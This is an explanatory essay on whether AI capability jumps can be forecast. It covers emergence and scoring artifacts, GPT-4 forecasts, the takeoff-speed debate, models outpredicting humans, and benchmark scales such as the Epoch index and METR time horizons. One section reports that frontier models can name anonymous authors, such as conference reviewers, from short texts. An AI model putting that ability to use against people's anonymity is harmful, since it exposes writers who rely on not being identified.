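Experts sometimes blamed the flat part of a curve on a model's design when the cause was insufficient scale. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The full-size GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's left-to-right reading of text, and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

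Some techniques were also emergent. Asking a model to write out its intermediate reasoning helped only above roughly 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and one method of training models to follow instructions made smaller models worse. The thresholds also varied between model families. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it improved on the same arithmetic problems.

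*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of these jumps to the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the grader gives credit only when all five digits are right, the score is roughly the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power, the same formula as in the fifty-step example. The score can stay near zero while the accuracy per digit climbs steadily.

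"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of grading method produces sudden jumps in ability, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing grading, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The paper then graded the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, and the curves became smooth. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions, so the paper also tested the models on many more problems. With enough questions, even the smallest models beat chance.

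The team also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence. Two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that experts had labeled as emergent. Multiple-choice scores jump for a different reason: a model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the right option first. When the team rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, LaMDA's jumps disappeared too. The team could also produce "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

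This is strong evidence that many of the jumps do not reflect a sudden change inside the model, but it is less helpful for forecasting. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent tasks the loss improved while the score was still flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the score would start to rise sharply. The harsh score also matters to someone who needs a correct invoice, because a total with one wrong digit is wrong.

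Later work has tried to find the thresholds in advance. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested saved copies of models from different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Scores began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when they used smooth measures, including the Brier score, which contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues for these two exams. They proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. That would link loss to ability, but finding a threshold still requires training a model past it.

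Performance on multiple-choice tests is especially hard to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the other three options share the remaining 70% equally, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

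*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that accuracy in controlled experiments often follows a simple power law in compute. The trend frequently breaks when researchers compare models from different developers, partly because post-training brings out different amounts of what each model learned. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts task scores with neural networks instead of fixed formulas, reports that reliable prediction is still a challenge.

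The metric explanation has not settled the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases of emergence but not all. However, much of the review's evidence for real transitions comes from single training runs, and a model learning something suddenly during training differs from a larger model being able to do what a smaller one never could.

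### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI had a practical reason to care about prediction, since it could afford to train a model of GPT-4's size only once and could not adjust the settings by trial and error. Its successful forecast of GPT-4's loss used a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to its smaller models and made the prediction shortly after the large training run began. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code to avoid testing the model on text it had already seen.

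OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model passes one if the code it writes works. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^−k

Here α and k are positive constants, and this α is unrelated to the one in the 2022 law. The fifty-step example shows why a formula like this might work. In that example, −ln of the success rate is the number of steps times the error per step, so if the error follows a power law, −ln of the success rate does too.

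OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, and it was accurate for the group of problems that OpenAI showed in detail. It did almost as well on the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method could use only problems that every one of the smaller models solved at least once in a large number of attempts. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method cannot predict an ability that small models never show.

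Extrapolating other trends would have given wrong predictions. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI gave the task as an example of what remained hard to predict, and published no advance forecast for the bar exam or the other exams that made GPT-4 famous.

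### Extending the benchmarks themselves

Before GPT-4 existed, Lukas Finnveden tried to relate loss to ability more directly. His post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* uses the test scores of eight models of different sizes trained by Brown and colleagues, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the maximum as 1, and plotted them against each model's loss. Most categories improved at a similar rate and in a nearly straight line. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose sharply, which Finnveden thought was mainly because these are narrow tasks with a trick to learn. The third exception was a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, on which only the largest model had begun to make progress.

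Finnveden extended the curves with both straight lines and S-curves, which flatten out as a score approaches its maximum. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, a little pessimistic. He then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute each level of loss would take. He thought models were unlikely to beat many of the benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute.

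GPT-4, trained with roughly 64 times GPT-3's compute, provides a partial test. OpenAI reports that it scored 96.3% on a set of grade-school science questions and 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, which leaves little room for improvement on either. It had more room to improve on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 87.5%, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic, where it scored 80.9 out of 100. GPT-4 also used better methods, which a curve fitted to smaller versions of GPT-3 could not take into account.

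People who relied on judgment were further off. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, as Hoffmann and colleagues report. Chinchilla had passed 63.4% by March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year later.

Even a perfect forecast of these scores would not have shown when models would become superhuman. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that none of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so no score on them could be direct evidence that a model had passed those limits. Finnveden's best guess was that a model that beat them all would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

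### Do smooth curves foretell anything that matters?

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent thinkers about AI risk, disagreed about this question. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to transform the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s, expected abrupt change. Scott Alexander summarized their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

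Christiano argued that whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. Yudkowsky replied that progress may look smooth in retrospect, once we know which quantity to plot, but not to the people living through it. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the growth rate is the same.

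Another participant plotted record scores on the Penn Treebank and concluded that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern considered this answer precise but thought it addressed the wrong question. People could use the curve to predict that a model's loss would be lower, but not to find the loss at which it would learn from a few examples, support a profitable business or break into computers. Gwern argued that the smooth line is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and breakthrough.

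Yudkowsky agreed. He thought one could predict the jumps from the smooth curve only after watching the same thing happen on a few other planets and noting where on the curve each ability appeared.

Christiano answered that he did not rely on loss. He said that people extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, and he was willing to forecast benchmarks, revenue and the jobs that AI would do. If those were the wrong measures, he said, Yudkowsky should propose better ones. Christiano also thought the main lesson of GPT-3 was that trends had continued where pessimists had expected them to break. Another participant said that loss had been a good guide for a Google chatbot, because people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were had risen almost linearly as its perplexity fell.

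Go programs and human players are rated on the same scale, so anyone can estimate when the programs will start to beat the best human by extending the trend in their ratings to that player's rating. In 2021, researchers could extend the trend in language models' prediction error, but they didn't know how low the error had to fall before a given ability would appear. OpenAI could forecast performance on HumanEval because small models already solved the problems occasionally, which showed how much they had to improve. Nobody could answer Gwern's questions about an ability that no model had yet shown.

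## Why might a text predictor surpass people in ways nobody can name in advance?

Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so a model trained on human writing might gain abilities that people lack. Some people thought this was impossible, and that Gwern's question therefore had an easy answer. They reasoned that because people wrote the text, a program that learns to continue it should end up writing like a person, or at best like the cleverest person in the training data.

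### Harder to predict than to write

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates this with a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. One line might be "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A language model processes the line from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the two primes.

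There are 21 two-digit primes. If each is a single token, a model that has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next gives each a probability of 1/21, and its error is ln 21, or about 3.0. A model that can factor has an error close to 0. Training therefore pushes the model to learn to factor, even though the writer of the text never factored anything.

Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to produce. A scientist reads a result off an instrument and types it into a paper, while a model has to guess the result from the description of the experiment. A reporter writes down what happened yesterday, which the model has to forecast. Someone can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because the model has to work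 out which mistake the writer will make.

A model can lower its loss by inferring things the text never states, such as who is writing, what they know and what happened. The resulting abilities are hard to list in advance because developers choose the text and the loss, but not which regularities the model uses to lower that loss. The model could use anything that leaves a trace in writing, including traces no reader has ever noticed.

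### How much the argument proves

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would also require understanding everything observable. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

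Kulveit focuses on how a system with limited resources uses them. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but we learn little about people from their failure to do so. Random slips in someone's writing are much like lottery numbers, so a model would waste effort trying to predict them. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the thinking that leads to it, which makes the predictor more like an imitator.

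Paul Christiano added the example of a rock paper scissors player who sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but the player can win a third of the games without doing anything difficult.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had meant only to refute the idea that imitating human text cannot produce abilities beyond human ones. Kulveit and Christiano both accepted that point. The argument shows that human ability is not an upper limit, but it cannot show how capable a real model will become. Another commenter saw no reason to believe that existing designs, with realistic limits on size and training text, would ever predict well enough for the absence of that limit to matter.

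### People against small models

Two earlier estimates implied that people predict text better than GPT-3. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error a person would, and a popular presentation put human perplexity at about 12, compared with GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 to a study in which people had only rated how human various sentences seemed. The study fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond them. The team, mostly from Redwood Research, decided to measure human prediction directly.

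In the first experiment, 60 people earned $30 an hour playing an online game. They guessed each token of a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

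The game was somewhat unfair to people, who had never studied how the program cuts words into fragments. Counting only tokens that were whole words narrowed the gap considerably, though the models still led. But this filter also removes many rare names, whose frequencies models know better than people do, and that could also explain the narrowing.

A single best guess is not quite what language models learn to produce, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. That requires the probability a person gives to the true next token, and nobody can fill in probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The team asked for comparisons instead. If r(x, y) is how many times as likely the person considers token x as the true token y, then the person's probability for y is:

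h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible token x, including y itself. Suppose that only three words could follow "I speak fluent", and that someone considers "English" half as likely as "Greek", and "French" a quarter as likely as "Greek". The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so this person gives "Greek" a probability of 1/1.75, or about 57%.

To avoid asking about the whole vocabulary, the team used the smallest GPT-2 model to propose plausible alternatives, and estimated the sum from those:

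h(y) ≈ 1 / average of [r(x, y) / g(x)]

Here g(x) is the probability that the small GPT-2 gives to x. Dividing by it gives more weight to tokens the model rarely proposes, because they represent others that participants weren't asked about. The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons between a real token and one from the model. For each pair, they estimated the probability that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. People predicted less accurately than the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

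The estimate of human perplexity is rough, and its errors pull in both directions:

- With only about ten alternatives per passage, the method usually misses the rare ones that would add most to the sum. That makes people look better than they are. In a check with other language models, using about 40 alternatives, this lowered the estimated loss by up to 0.5 bits.
- People are bad at expressing confidence as a number, and some found the scoring confusing. Anyone who ticked 1% for the real token was recorded as considering the other one 99 times as likely. That makes people look worse.
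- The calculation treats all participants as if they had the same probabilities in mind, and it covers only 120 passages.

The team thought the gap between people and models was too large for sampling error to explain. The finding that people do worse than models is credible, especially since the simpler guessing game gave the same result, but the exact human perplexity is still unknown.

This changes one of the milestones in the argument from past jumps, human-level text prediction. Gwern had estimated that reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but according to the Redwood measurements, GPT-2 had passed it by 2019 without anyone noticing.

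### Naming an author from a few hundred words

If surpassing people at prediction produces unexpected abilities, recognizing authors could plausibly be one. An author's next word is easier to predict once you know who the author is, so pretraining rewards a model for identifying the author.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. It answered "Kelsey Piper", she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It gave the same answer for a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. A week before, the previous version of Claude had credited her unpublished film review to someone else.

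Other writers got mixed results. *Claude knows who you are* (2026), by a blogger who calls himself a very minor internet personality, reports that Claude claimed not to know him when he asked directly but reliably named him from his writing. The journalist Tom Chivers also got a correct answer, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which may have been in the model's training data. *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* reports that Claude could not identify its author, who had blogged for over ten years, and that it sometimes mistook writers in Piper's circle for Piper. A tendency to guess Piper too often would make the model look more accurate in Piper's own tests.

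*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes a much larger test, using 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. Five models each saw one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model, for 5%. When the team gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

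It is hard to imagine any person doing this. A colleague might recognize a few dozen styles, but not thousands.

A model's knowledge of who works on each topic explains part of the result. In a separate test on 34 new research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Some texts also contain obvious clues. In public reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of the others.

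The ability also depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each conference reviewer from 0 to 3, given only the name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named 69% of commenters with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but 2% of those with none. This fits the idea that the ability comes from pretraining, although more reasoning before answering also helped with people slightly familiar to the model.

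The models' explanations are a poor guide to how they identify a text's author. Piper found many of them absurd, such as ChatGPT's explanation that her college essay clearly came from a future explainer of complex policy. Desai and colleagues got more plausible ones. Fable 5.2's explanation for identifying one journal reviewer cited, among other things, British-style spelling with faintly non-native syntax, and 96% of the verifiable claims in other models' explanations had outside support. But even a true observation about a text may not be what led the model to the name.

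Researchers had long dismissed plain prompting even for the simple task of telling AI writing from human writing. A harder task is to judge both whether a person or an AI wrote a text and whether a person or an AI had the ideas for it. In 2024, GPT-4o got both answers right in just 27% of cases. The best models of late 2026 reached 91%. Across 61 models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. Researchers can now extend that trend, but only because someone thought to test whether models could do this.

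### Better than every player in the training data

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal offered chess as a counterexample, arguing that a future GPT trained only on human games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to even today's chess programs. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the order of the text matters. If the training games named the winner before listing the moves, a user could start with "White wins" and have the model continue, which might produce better play than any in the data.

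In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model can play chess better than the people whose games it was trained on. They trained small transformers on move lists from the chess site Lichess, without telling them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was given only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of about 1500 when tested against a standard chess program.

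They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable option almost every time. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and the reason this cannot beat the best source is simple. If *k* players contribute equally, the trained model's probability for a move y in position x is their average:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

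The model's expected result is then the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's. But suppose that each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each with a probability of 10%. Because the mistakes are split among six moves, a model that always picks the most popular move, in effect letting the players vote, is right every time, while a model that copies the players' proportions is right only 40% of the time.

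Real players share many mistakes, so the gain was smaller. For the model trained on games between players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few critical positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' errors were less varied, so a vote could correct fewer of them.

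So titotal was wrong to say that a model must stay at the level of its sources, but a rating of 1500 is still ordinary for an amateur chess player. Zhang and colleagues themselves stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. Its experiments use an artificial world of facts about invented people and places, which simulated experts write about.

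Voting also worked when each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When most people share a misconception, voting fails, but a model can still do better by learning from specialists if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. With enough specialists, the model answered nearly everything correctly, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

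The hardest test required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither alone could say where the company's founder was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

Combining knowledge could produce many surprises. The artificial world had 5,000 areas of expertise, or about 12.5 million pairs, and nobody could check in advance which pairs would yield something useful. But the surprises would still be combinations of things that people knew. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

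### Does the extra skill matter to anyone?

The experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that human text does not limit a model to human level, but they do not show that abilities above that level are valuable. GPT-2 beat people at predicting text but could not count cookies on plates. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing sensibly requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires the right probability for every plausible one. A model therefore uses part of its capacity on details that readers never notice.

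A commenter, Ward A, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A reader cares whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives that word no more weight than "rainy" or "capital". Ward A concluded that tests of the skills people value underestimate these models, since GPT-4 rivaled people at those skills only as a by-product of predicting everything else. A skeptic could conclude from the same fact that most of the superhuman skill goes into guessing words like "rainy".

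*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead over people may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that skill at prediction may also fail to carry over to long pieces of writing. A model is trained only on text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own words, so an early mistake can lead to more. For example, it might write a chess commentary that mentions the capture of a queen still on the board, and then make further errors.

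The extra skill is sometimes useful. A model can identify the author of a text when simply asked to, which matters a great deal to anyone who reviews a colleague's paper anonymously. But we can't infer from one valuable ability what share of the gains is valuable.

A more detailed version of the Redwood game could show whether models predict outcomes better than experts do. Researchers could score both on the words that report an outcome, such as the result of an experiment or the verdict in a trial, separately from other words. The texts should be written after the models' training ended, and the experts should have time to think. If the models led only on filler words and rare names, the skeptics would be right about most of the extra skill. A clear lead on outcomes would mean that the models could foresee things experts could not.

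Christiano proposed a way to test where a model's useful thinking comes from. The model predicts how a news story will turn out, then writes the reasoning of a person trying to predict the same thing. If the imitated reasoning gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability consists of thinking steps copied from people. Better direct forecasts would suggest that it has learned something people don't write down. In 2023 Christiano thought that each approach was better in some ways, and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically relevant tasks.

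Researchers would have to run both tests on models that have only been pretrained, because a superhuman skill in a finished model could come from synthetic data, human feedback or other training techniques. A later review comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* calls the original question "academic" by 2024 because developers were also using these techniques.

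## Why is it hard to say how large a jump was, or what the next one would bring?

Exam results, chess ratings and prediction error can all show that one model is better than another. But forecasting "another jump of the same size" also requires knowing how much better the model is, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

### Order, distance and a true zero

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in what is being measured, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Twenty meters is twice as long as ten, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point where water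 freezes.

Suppose we rate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 1, 2 and 3, so that the two jumps are equal. If only the order of the ratings means anything, we could just as correctly use 1, 2 and 10, which would show progress speeding up, or 1, 9 and 10, which would show it slowing sharply.

To speak of "another jump of the same size", we need an interval scale, and to say "ten times more capable", we need a ratio scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have neither for AI. In a good measure, the number has to correspond to the thing being measured, and that thing to what we care about. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

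### Test scores, ratings and loss

If two models score 30% and 50% on a math benchmark, the one with 50% is probably better at math, but the size of the 20-point gap is harder to interpret. The FrontierMath benchmark had 300 very hard problems, so a model could gain 20 points by learning one skill that solves 60 similar problems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses this example to show why a sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden rise in ability. The people who assemble a benchmark choose how many problems of each kind to include, so equal gains in ability can add more points in some parts of the scale than in others.

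Elo ratings, which chess players use, do have equal intervals. If R is a player's rating, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, whether the players are rated 1200 and 1100 or 2800 and 2700. The scale works for chess because winning at chess is almost the same as being good at it. But if one model beats another on 999 out of 1,000 programming problems, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, and few people would call it a thousand times better at programming.

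Loss has a true zero and can be measured without judges, but a model with half the loss need not be twice as capable. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly but which correlates weakly with intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as smart.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, much as an IQ test combines many puzzles. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m scores on benchmark b as follows:

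score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α indicates how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program adjusts all the C, D and α values together until the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change the formula's predicted scores, so the team set one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

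GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On WinoGrande, the formula gives:

GPT-4: 1 / (1 + e^−1.60) ≈ 83%

GPT-5: 1 / (1 + e^−2.65) ≈ 93%

OpenAI had reported 87.5% for GPT-4, so the formula is a few points off. On an imaginary harder benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score 4% and GPT-5 50%. The same 1.05-unit gap between the models produces a difference of 10 points on one test and 46 on the other. The index is meant to recover that gap from the scores.

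Epoch AI rescaled the numbers for its public version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It describes the scale as linear, meaning a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis objects that this equality comes from the formula. With a slope of 1, improving from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does improving from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different units. Lewis accepts that this would hardly change the overall picture, and worries more about the choice of benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Around the same time, researchers published many new tests of math, coding and multi-step reasoning. The index began to rise faster in mid-2024. Either the models improved faster, or the new tests happened to measure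 what the new models did best.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities in units of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR researcher David Rein explains in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, that the aim was to have "a Y-axis" for progress over many years.

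METR timed people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to about ten hours. One of the shortest is to say which of several files probably contains a password, and GPT-2 could do it. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes, and Rein thought models had reached that level roughly with GPT-4. Among the longest is repairing a neural network that someone has scrambled, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR gives each model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

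horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is larger when success falls off more steeply. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 and less than 4 minutes when β is 0.5.

Rein chose length over difficulty because models could already solve olympiad problems that almost no one can solve, yet they failed at errands. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out a drawback. Multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who can do them, although far fewer people can solve the equation.

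A model with a four-hour time horizon cannot necessarily work alone for four hours or be trusted with every four-hour job. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Even for software, METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

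### The same models on two scales

Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers could predict METR's time horizons with a simple formula. In minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table applies it to five OpenAI models. The horizons are the formula's results, which differ somewhat from METR's own measurements.

| Model | Capability | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
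| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.17 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.51 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 108 minutes | 62 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 181 minutes | 73 minutes |

The step from o3 to GPT-5 is the smallest of the four in units of capability but the largest in minutes. Progress therefore looks fairly steady when the capability column is plotted and explosive when the minutes are.

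Treating minutes as a unit of ability leads to strange results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719, so that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research. Lewis notes that, by the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Lewis suspects that the explosion arises partly because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially as it gets harder for them. A steady gain in ability would then show up as exponential growth in task length. Times also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example. It uses an alternative horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of people. The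 resulting 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, would fall to 36 minutes if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

The best defense of these measures is that they agree even though they weren't built to. The capability numbers are calculated without dates, training compute or task lengths, yet the best models' numbers rise in a nearly straight line over time. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to about 60% of the models, and on the rest it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Lewis replies that the agreement may come from a shared flaw, since both measures combine older, easier tests with newer ones that separate models more sharply.

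METR also argues that the rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. Its tasks differ in length by a factor of around 10,000, so a twofold error has little effect on the trend. But the trend still depends on which tasks are included. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon changed only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Forecasts are even less reliable. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the data equally well. One curve reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, and another reaches it between mid-2028 and early 2032.

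We can still make rough comparisons without an exact scale. Lewis observes that nobody has a unit of democracy, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, we can say that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than a routine update. But the argument from past jumps requires us to say that some later step was equal to it, and rough comparisons don't allow that.

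### The preschooler, the pupil and the high schooler

Aschenbrenner's school comparison is not based on any single test, though it seems to supply the missing scale because everyone knows roughly how much a child learns between preschool and the end of high school. Situational Awareness cites handpicked writing and some easy reading questions for GPT-2, simple poems, marketing copy and a sentence with a made-up word for GPT-3, and mostly exams and code for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner chose examples of what had impressed people about each model and asked at what age a child would be impressive for doing the same. The comparison therefore measures adults' surprise at least as much as the models' ability.

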